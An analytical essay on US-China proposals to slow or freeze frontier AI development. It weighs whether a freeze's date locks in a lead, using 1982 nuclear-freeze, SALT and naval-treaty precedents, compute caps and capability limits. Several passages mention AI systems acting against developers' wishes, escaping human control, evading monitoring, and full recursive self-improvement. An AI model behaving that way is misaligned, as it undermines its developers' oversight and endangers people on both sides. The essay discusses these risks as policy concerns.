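Chinese critics said a slowdown would preserve the American lead. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that whoever is in front and struggling to stay there wants all the others to slow down. He was talking about companies, but the model makes the same prediction about when governments offer a freeze. Xiang Ligang, also a telecoms analyst, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to cut off its chips.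 An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The Chinese government's response was less specific. On 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the American discussion "fear-mongering". Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry described the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But according to *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarizes Global Times coverage, the ministry was answering American accusations about distillation, so the remark may not have been about slowing down.

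Some Chinese scientists objected to any slowdown, whichever side it favoured. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He thought regulation should make AI systems trustworthy instead of restricting development. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks the next day, and Faisal (2026) repeated them in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

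#### The American objection

American opponents said that a slowdown would help China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on 15 September that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium on AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is sometimes grouped with Johnson, said only that staying ahead of China was important and that AI companies should be accountable for what they create. President Trump said the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep that lead, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. The headline of an article by Leavy (2026) in the online magazine UnHerd called Amodei's plan "a gift to China".

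These two objections are mostly about different policies. Johnson described a halt that binds American companies while Chinese companies carry on. If China kept its pace, it would eventually overtake the United States, whatever the date of the halt. Ma and Xiang described a slowdown that binds both countries, or one combined with export controls on China, which would leave the United States ahead. A halt on any date would therefore favour China if only American companies stopped, and the United States, at least at first, if both countries did.

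According to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026), Amodei said in December that he would back a pause only if it was verifiable and included China. He also doubted that a temporary halt would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he preferred broader measures to slow AI worldwide, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation.

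#### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei's limit can be expressed in months. Epoch AI estimates that China lags by seven months on average. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their current pace, the Americans would take 14 months to make seven months' progress. They would gain seven extra months for safety work, but the Chinese would have caught up by the end.

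That is less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. To slow down for a whole year, American companies would need either a longer lead or a slowdown in China as well. This helps to explain why a plan for slowing down includes controls on chips, since anything that holds China back lets American companies slow down for longer without losing their lead. The same controls make it harder to persuade China to join.

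Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that counting the American lead in months understates it. Parrack sees the main American advantage as compute, since the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research and other work, that compute provides speed and labour, so the United States could give up some months of its lead and remain in the stronger position. Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong: China might pool its compute while American companies cannot, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

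### An example with a seven-month lag

Suppose the United States and China both stop at the level they have reached, as Forsberg's freeze would have required. New American records came about every three months from late 2024 to late 2025, but many were small improvements, so this example assumes a new generation every four months. The lag is seven months, and the American releases begin in month 0:

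| Month of the freeze | Generations released by the United States | Generations matched by China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 18 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 19 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The United States is always ahead, by two generations for three months out of every four and by one generation for the remaining month. Moving the freeze by six months leaves the lead unchanged for half of all starting dates, lowers it from two generations to one for a quarter of them, and raises it from one to two for the other quarter.

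The highest score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so each generation in the example adds 4.7 points. The American lead is therefore either 4.7 or 9.3 points and averages 8.2.

China could also expect that average if the race continued with the same lag. A freeze on a bad date would leave China 9.3 points behind instead of 8.2, so the date would set it back 1.2 points. On a good date China would be 3.5 points better off than in the race. The United States could gain 1.2 points or lose 3.5, depending on the date. In the model of alternating leads, by contrast, a bad date could turn two equal rivals into a leader and a follower for as long as the freeze lasted.

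Other plausible figures change the size of the US lead. With a new generation every three months, the United States is two generations ahead on two-thirds of dates and three ahead on the rest. With a new generation every six months and a lag of four months, the shortest Epoch AI has measured since 2023, China is level on a third of dates. China would be ahead on some dates only if it released a generation before the United States did.

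#### Whether the gap would have closed

The example assumes that the lag would stay at seven months without a freeze. Suppose a three-year freeze holds it there. If the lag would otherwise have shrunk by two months a year, it would have averaged four months, so the freeze leaves China three months further behind on average. If it would have grown by two months a year, it would have averaged ten months, so the freeze leaves China three months closer on average. Three months are worth 3.5 points, about three times what China could lose from a badly chosen date.

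The two sides disagree about the trend. Qi, writing in the Global Times, attributes American calls for a slowdown to anxiety about Chinese progress, and cites Stanford's figure of a 2.7 per cent gap, which is based on users' votes. On the American side, Parrack expects the American advantage in compute to become more valuable as AI improves.

If Chinese leaders expect to catch up and American leaders expect to pull away, both will believe they would lose out under a freeze, and both may refuse it. One side must be wrong about the trend, but a negotiator cannot prove which. This disagreement is harder to overcome than the choice of date, since a later date would not settle it.

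### Four kinds of freeze

In the example, each side stops where it is. An AI freeze could take other forms, and the companies that called for pacing had not settled on one. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, asked whether the standard should be model capability, the use of computing power, or how companies divide their resources between running current models and developing new ones.

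The four rules below differ in what they would do to the American lead after the first day:

| Rule | Ahead at the start | Effect of starting six months later | What both sides could still build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute per training run | United States | Cap is higher; United States still ahead | Chips, better training methods, more runs |
| Halt on models above a set capability | United States | Ceiling is higher; United States still ahead | Chips, cheaper models, wider use |
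| Halt on chip production and data-centre building | United States, by about 9 to 1 in compute | Lead probably a little larger | Better models and software for existing chips |
| Halt on AI doing AI research | United States | Lead possibly much larger | Chips, and models that human researchers develop |

#### A cap on compute per training run

A cap limits how many calculations a developer may use to train one model. If governments set it at the size of the largest run so far, American companies would have to stop making their runs bigger, while Chinese companies could grow theirs until they reached the cap. The rule would therefore not freeze both countries at their existing levels.

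China's smaller stock of chips would slow its climb to the cap. Suppose an American company trains a model at the cap using 5 per cent of all American compute for three months. With a ninth as much compute in total, Chinese developers would need 45 per cent of China's stock for three months, or 5 per cent of it for 27 months. They could reach the cap quickly only by pooling their chips, the first danger that Parrack considers.

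Starting the freeze later would raise the cap. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a six-month delay would double the cap, and China would need twice as many chips to reach it. The United States would be ahead on either date, but the earlier date would suit China better unless its stock of chips was growing just as fast.

A cap would not stop models from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computation. The side with more chips can run more experiments to find these improvements. Engineers similarly made the Minuteman II more accurate through repairs, without changing the number of weapons that a treaty would have counted.

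#### A halt on models above a set capability

If the two governments set the limit at the level of the best existing model, China could catch up, and then both would have to stop. If scaling01's projection of 11 months to match Mythos Preview is right, the American lead in models would disappear within a year. It might take longer, because Chinese companies have learned partly from American models and would have no new ones to learn from.

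American leaders would have more reason than Chinese leaders to call this rule unfair, because their companies would have to stop at once while Chinese companies could continue until they caught up. Trump wants to keep the American lead, but a common ceiling would let China close it whatever the date. Setting the date six months later would raise the ceiling by about 7 points on Epoch AI's index and delay Chinese parity, but would not prevent it.

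The rule would also have to specify whether it covers models that a company uses without releasing, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the halt applied only to releases, a company could keep improving its models in private, and its lead would grow even as the gap between released models closed. If the halt applied to training, a company with an unreleased model above the line would have to give it up or persuade the other side to accept it.

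Equal models would not give the two countries equal power. The United States could run about nine times as many copies as China, and Parrack expects this to matter for the economy and, if necessary, for the armed forces. But Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that the country with the best model may not benefit most from it. An AI-guided drone also depends on minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, and China might use AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A freeze on capability would not stop any of these from changing, and it is not obvious which country would gain more.

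#### A halt on chip production and data-centre building

This rule would come closest to Forsberg's ban on producing weapons, and it would preserve the largest American advantage. It would have to cover the factories in Taiwan that make Nvidia's chips as well as those in the United States and China.

In the short run, the rule might still be better for China than carrying on. China has about a ninth of the American stock of compute, but Huawei's output in 2026 is only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's. As an invented example, suppose American companies have 9 units of compute and add 6 a year, while Chinese companies have 1 unit and add half a unit a year. A halt today keeps the ratio at 9 to 1, while a halt in six months leaves 12 units against 1.25, or 9.6 to 1. The real ratio depends on how many Nvidia chips go to other countries and how many China can buy or smuggle.

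Over a longer period, the rule would hurt China more than any of the others would. Chinese companies need their own chip industry to escape American export controls, and Huawei plans its first stacked processors for 2030. A halt lasting into the 2030s would cancel them. China would then be in the position Reagan described in 1982, with its answer to the other side's advantage still in development. The difference is that waiting a few years would not give China the lead, because Nvidia plans better designs of its own.

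Amodei's proposal to stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China resembles half of this rule, because it would limit Chinese growth in compute without limiting American growth. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models and says democracies mainly need to avoid squandering their lead in it. The Chinese complaint about preserving an American advantage therefore fits the chip controls much better than pacing, which would use up some of that advantage.

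If a freeze halted only hardware, both sides could keep improving their models and software. China could do so partly by distilling American models, and the gap in models might narrow while the gap in compute stayed the same.

#### A halt on AI doing AI research

Amodei believes that AI has been advancing far faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that his second essay proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A complete halt on AI doing AI research would go further than that limit.

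American companies would probably be ahead when the freeze starts, because they have better models and can run more copies of them as researchers. Six months could matter a great deal under this rule. Suppose China is 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index and both sides are gaining 14 points a year. If automated research doubled the American rate and the Chinese rate stayed the same, the gap would reach 15 points in six months.

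The Chinese rate would probably rise too, since Chinese companies also use AI in their research and many of their models are free to download. But with a ninth of the compute, they could run fewer automated researchers. China would therefore gain most from an early freeze, and the United States would have the stronger case for delay. The Global Times makes the reverse argument, that the United States wants others to stop because it is finding it harder to stay ahead.

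The rule would be hard to write because programmers in AI companies already use AI to write code, and a ban would have to separate that ordinary assistance from a system that designs and runs its own experiments. Inspectors could not see the difference from outside a building. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have a better chance because they would have access to a company's internal work, but China would have to admit them too.

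### What carries over from 1982

In both cases, the same rule would affect the two sides unequally because they start from different positions. Weapons or activities outside the agreement would also keep changing the balance. In a freeze that covered only models, as in Gan's example, chips would do this, as Soviet air defences would have under the 1982 proposal.

The closest precedent for the Chinese objection is the Soviet refusal of Johnson's freeze in 1964, which also concerned the level of forces. Refusing would mean continued competition, which would leave China about 8.2 points behind if its lag held steady.

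### What does not carry over

#### One side leads on every date

In 1982 an American official could argue that a freeze later in the decade would be fairer, once the MX and Trident II had arrived. Chinese officials cannot name a later date when they would expect to be ahead in either models or chips. Waiting could help them only if the gap closed. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could instead make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report on whether Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the lead became durable.

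#### Releases come faster than treaties

With a new AI generation every four months, a one-year freeze would interrupt three generations. Negotiations as long as those for the first SALT agreement would span more than seven, so nobody could tell at the start of the talks whether the United States would be one generation ahead or two when the freeze began. Neither government could do much to arrange a favourable date, and either could lose one if the talks ran a month late.

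A halt by one side can also be too short to matter. Parekh recalls that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. That is about a tenth of the average Chinese lag.

#### Software can be copied

The Soviet Union could not copy the Minuteman force the way a rival can copy an AI model. Anyone who steals a finished model's numerical settings has the model itself, and distillation can transfer some of its abilities without theft. The United States could therefore lose its real lead in models during a freeze while keeping its official one. Amodei's plan includes better security at AI companies and action against distillation, and both would make a lead easier to keep in a race or a freeze.

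Chips are much harder to copy than AI models. The lock-in objection is therefore stronger against a halt on hardware than against a halt on models, even though models look like the more natural counterpart to missiles.

#### Private companies build the models

Reagan and Brezhnev could order their own weapons programmes to stop. In September 2026 the proposal to slow AI development came from company heads, and Trump and Xi both rejected it, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). American companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law. Leicht added that a slowdown would remove little of the risk if even one major developer refused to join.

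The date would also matter to American AI companies, which take turns in the lead as the superpowers did in the model. A freeze in late November 2025 would have left Google first on Epoch AI's index, and one in April 2026 would have left Anthropic first. The 1982 objection about timing therefore applies better to rival American companies than to the United States and China.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested another commercial motive, noting that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) added that the companies calling for a slowdown were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares to the public. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a company that believed the danger was real and expected its rivals to carry on would behave the same way. Anthropic's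 early promise to admit evaluators is some evidence of sincerity. Keeping that promise would mean giving up some secrecy but would not, by itself, slow the company down.

#### The technology is dangerous to both sides

The main danger in 1982 was that the two countries might use their arsenals against each other in a crisis. Amodei also worries that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes. A serious accident at an American company could harm China, and one at a Chinese company could harm the United States, even if the two governments were on good terms. Chinese experts quoted by Chen likewise said that no winner could escape the risks of AI.

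Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming, when he discusses China, that the state will keep control of it. The criticism is only partly fair. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that even if they avoided this they would be able to dominate democracies. He was describing two possible bad outcomes, although he did not explain how a small lead in models would produce military dominance.

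A shared danger also makes an unfavourable date easier to accept. If China's lag stays steady, it loses at most a quarter of a generation from the date, so even a modest shared danger would outweigh the loss. This argument fails if Chinese leaders think the danger is negligible or expect to close the gap soon.

Leaders in both capitals have played down the danger. Guo called the American warnings fear-mongering, and Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" describing things that would not happen. Singer thinks the Chinese position reflects rivalry with the United States more than a settled view, and that it may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments start by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns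 and by sharing research. That would give both governments a better estimate of what they lose without a freeze, though it would not settle which side gains from one.

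## Can a freeze be written so that its date matters less?

A freeze can be written so that its date matters less, but every way of doing so makes the agreement longer and harder to explain. That was a drawback in 1982, because the freeze campaign owed much of its growth to plain wording, according to the National Academies. An AP/NBC poll that April found 74 per cent of respondents in favour of a verifiable freeze by both countries, and in November simply worded resolutions won on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where they appeared. Opponents in the House of Representatives spent weeks attaching amendments, and by the time the House passed its resolution in 1983, the text was "a complex set of sometimes contradictory provisions".

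### Equal ceilings

An equal ceiling sets the same final level for both sides, whatever each has on the day they sign. A side below the ceiling may build up to it, and a side above it must cut down to it. SALT II, the arms agreement that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, set a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each country, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 and would have had to scrap about 250. Supporters of the SALT process could therefore say that it went further than a freeze, which required no cuts.

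Suppose the two sides in the model of alternating leads agree in year 6 on a ceiling of 20, when A is at 10 and B is at 15. A fields its next generation in year 10 and reaches 20. B may field only half of its next generation, reaches 20 in year 15, and they stay level from then on. If they had agreed in year 1, both would have reached 20 in the same years, so the date has no lasting effect. However, the two forces together grow from 25 to 40, and a freeze is meant to prevent such growth. A ceiling of 10 would avoid it, but B would have to scrap a third of its force.

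A ceiling that leaves room to grow helps the trailing side only if that side pays for the growth. SALT II separately limited each side to 820 ICBMs with several warheads. The Soviet force grew to 818, but the American force never exceeded 550, even though the limit had room for all 200 MX missiles that Carter wanted. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official writing for CSBA, a defence research institute in Washington, describes the same pattern after the naval treaty of 1922. The United States never built the fleet that the treaty allowed, and Edelman thinks negotiating limits encouraged the shortfall.

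SALT II set equal totals for the two sides, but it also let the Soviet Union keep 308 launchers for the SS-18, the weapon that worried Americans most, and barred the United States from building any missile of that size. The lock-in objection therefore applied to that one class of weapon.

SALT II had a separate rule for the next generation that let each side test and deploy one new type of ICBM, which would have allowed the MX. But in the model, when each side gets one more generation, the date still decides who is ahead, though a few years later than under a freeze. If the rule starts in year 1, A ends at 20 and B at 15. If it starts in year 6, A ends at 20 and B at 25.

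The negotiators also had to define "new" for the rule, and they counted a missile as new if its size, launch weight or throw-weight changed by more than 5 per cent. Moscow counted the SS-24 as its one new type and described the SS-25 as a permitted improvement of the older SS-13. Washington called the SS-25 a second new type and a violation. The Senate never voted on SALT II, but Reagan promised in May 1982 not to undercut it, and the United States stayed within its limits until November 1986.

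### Different stopping dates

The side that has just finished a generation could stop first, while the other completes its own. The table applies this to the model. In the last column B stops in year 6 and A stops five years later:

| Years | No freeze | Both stop in year 6 | B stops in year 6, A in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | B leads by 5 | B leads by 5 | B leads by 5 |
| 10 to 15 | A leads by 5 | B leads by 5 | A leads by 5 |
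| 15 to 16 | B leads by 5 | B leads by 5 | A leads by 5 |
| Net over ten years | Level | B ahead by 50 unit-years | A ahead by 10 unit-years |

The five-year delay transfers the lead to A, which keeps it for as long as the freeze lasts. Over twenty years A would be 60 unit-years ahead, and B would have the same complaint A had before. A fairer version would let A field only half of its new generation. Both sides would then be at 15 from year 10, and the only imbalance would be B's lead of 20 unit-years before that. Negotiators would do better to bargain over how much of its new generation A may field than over the date of the freeze.

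A five-year delay for the United States in a 1982 freeze would have let it field its first MX missiles and most of its B-1Bs, but not Trident II. Moscow would have had to give up the SS-24 and SS-25 and watch the Americans build for five years, with only a promise that they would then stop. Staggered dates are easier to accept when the late starter is no threat. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries ten more years than rich ones to begin cutting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but the delay gave them no military advantage.

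The best precedent among military rivals is the naval treaty of 1922. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had proposed that the naval powers immediately stop building battleships for ten years and scrap the unfinished ones. Japan refused because it would have lost the *Mutsu*, which its navy regarded as complete. Under the final terms, Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States finished two battleships that Hughes had offered to scrap, and Britain, which had no battleships with guns as large, could build two new ones. Each country scrapped older ships in return.

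This matched the generations ship by ship and made an immediate halt acceptable. It also allowed five very powerful battleships that Hughes's original plan would have prevented. According to Edelman, the treaty left out smaller warships and took too little account of submarines and aircraft, and the powers kept competing in those.

### Trading one programme for another

A government can also agree to give up a weapon it is developing if its rival gives up one it has already fielded. Many American officials have argued that new programmes are worth funding for this reason alone. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, compared the claim with the record of four agreements and found the evidence weak.

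The first was the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The American system, called Safeguard, survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president, Spiro Agnew, broke a tie. The next year the Nixon administration defended it as something to trade. Woolf thinks Soviet leaders probably knew how thin Safeguard's support was, and may have wanted limits because they had doubts about the cost and feasibility of missile defence. The argument for such programmes is also contradictory, because a system cannot both prove a firm commitment and be expendable.

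The Scowcroft Commission justified the MX partly as another bargaining chip, to win cuts in the SS-18. The 1991 START treaty halved the number of warheads on the SS-18s but did not restrain the MX. Woolf found no evidence that the Reagan administration ever planned to cancel the MX. The new American weapons may have slowed the talks, because the negotiators spent much of the final years deciding how to count them.

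In the 1993 START II treaty, the United States agreed to eliminate the MX in exchange for Russia eliminating the SS-18 and SS-24. By then the Pentagon had lost interest in the MX, and Russia could not afford to maintain its old forces. Russia abandoned the treaty in 2002, after the United States left the missile defence treaty, and kept its SS-18s. If one side accepts a trade because it is weak, the trade may not last once that side recovers.

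The fourth case is closest to the 1982 dispute. The Soviet Union wanted a freeze on medium-range missiles in Europe, which would have let it keep its SS-20s, while Reagan wanted neither side to have any. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when NATO began deploying its missiles in late 1983, returned in 1985, and signed a treaty in 1987 under which it destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

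Woolf reasonably gives Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival at least as much credit as the American missiles, since the deployment by itself had only made the Soviet side leave the talks. But Woolf also reports that the United States and its allies thought Moscow unlikely to give up the SS-20 without facing a similar threat. Getting Moscow to give it up probably required both Gorbachev and the missiles.

The missiles were traded only after both sides had fielded them, which complicates the timing objection. If a planned weapon wins few concessions until it exists, the side with the later cycle has a reason to finish building before it bargains. Woolf concludes that the bargaining argument has served mainly as an excuse for funding every programme. The article grew out of work for Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, but the dates and votes it relies on are not in dispute.

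In 1983 a group of moderate senators proposed a more mechanical trade, which they called the build-down. In its first version, each side would have retired two old warheads for every new one it deployed, so fielding 1,000 MX warheads would have meant giving up 2,000 others. Modernization could continue while the totals fell, so neither side would have had to stop at a bad moment. On 31 October 1983 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment, and then 84 to 13 against setting aside the build-down. The drawback for freeze supporters was that the new warheads would be the accurate ones that Forsberg most wanted to prevent.

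### Short, renewable moratoria

A halt that lapses after a year unless both sides renew it limits the damage from a badly chosen date. In the model, a one-year halt in year 6 delays A's new generation from year 10 to year 11, so B leads for one extra year and A loses 5 unit-years. Under a ten-year freeze, A loses 50 unit-years. The loss per year is the same, but A can leave the renewable halt after the first year.

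The 1984 Democratic platform took this approach. It promised moratoria "for a fixed period during negotiations so long as the Soviets do the same", which would lead to a comprehensive freeze. The moratoria covered only a few activities, so much of what Forsberg had wanted to stop was left for later.

The nuclear test halt that began in 1958 shows that a short freeze can outlast its original term, but also that it rewards whichever side stays readier to start again. Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year, and the halt lasted nearly three. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, it had a large series of tests ready, and within two months it had exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. The United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. Under a short freeze, both sides therefore have to keep their laboratories and factories on standby, so they save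 much less money than they would under a long one.

A freeze preserves the gap that existed when it began, so the side that was behind has the same grievance every time the agreement comes up for renewal.

A short term has an extra advantage for an AI freeze. In Gan's example of a pause that stopped new models but not new chips, monitoring cost more than the pause was worth after about 19 months. Two governments that renewed a freeze every six months could change the rules before then. But a developer could spend the six months preparing a training run and start it the day the halt expired.

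### Limits on capability instead of a date

Some AI developers now want to stop at a set level of capability, whenever a company reaches it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" on 22 November 2026. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people could better understand and monitor what AI systems do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

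Perplexity is a measure from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The model gives some probability p to each token in the text. The average of −ln p over a test text is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss of OpenAI's models reaches about 0.68 to 0.7.

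Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and said OpenAI's pause in September on its most capable models had come at "a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

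A capability limit still implies a date, which depends on how fast models are improving. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied OpenAI's figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the limit were a loss 0.1 below that of the best existing model, OpenAI would reach it in four and a half years at the old rate and in less than eight months at the new one.

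#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The scale appears to be close to Epoch AI's,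 on which the frontier rises by about 14 points a year. If so, reinforcement learning alone can add a year of progress.

Second, a developer can change its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, which makes the limit very easy to evade. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He also wants developers to track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

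Those are better targets, but they are harder to quantify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Kaplan also works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and the capability scores in his examples are Anthropic's own ratings, though Epoch AI's scores for o1 and o3 are within two points of Anthropic's.

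Even the choice of units can favour one company. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models each have a total loss of 90 on a passage, they predict it equally well, but one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token and one that splits it into 150 has a loss of 0.6. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that a limit not adjusted for this would make Anthropic look closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy, but a negotiator from a company or country that did not choose the measure would want to check whether it favours anyone in other ways.

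#### Is a capability limit neutral?

The follower can keep improving while the leader waits at the limit, so how much it gains depends on how long the leader waits. Suppose American developers reach the limit with China seven months behind, and China keeps its pace. If the safety milestone takes 18 months to meet, China reaches the limit after seven and is level with the United States for the other eleven. If the milestone takes three months, the American lead falls from about 8.2 points to 4.7 before the race resumes. The United States would therefore prefer a milestone that is easy to meet and China would prefer a hard one, so they would argue over the safety test instead of the date.

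The limit also applies only to the models that developers train. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, warned that better training methods would keep accumulating while models stayed at the limit, and that China might steal those methods. The same accumulation could help the United States, and China could draw level by the agreed measure and still be behind. American developers would have more chips and research ready when the limit rose, so they might pull ahead again within months. If the limit covered only pretraining, they could keep improving their models by reinforcement learning in the meantime.

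Who has to meet the milestone matters too. If each developer had to prove its own safeguards, the one with the best safety research could resume development alone. If all of them could resume when one succeeded, the follower would gain from the leader's safety work, but a company could resume without anyone having tested its own models.

Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026) worked out what a cap on the compute used to improve models would have to cover in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* Such a cap has no end point that one country could reach first, but if both countries cut by the same proportion, the United States would still have about nine times as much compute for improving models as China.

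The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as improving its models, which would be easy to apply and hard to evade. Westover and Sheffield chose a longer definition so that companies could still spend compute on safety research and give outsiders access to their models. They suggested dropping the exemptions for narrow safety and product work if the longer definition proved too hard to apply.
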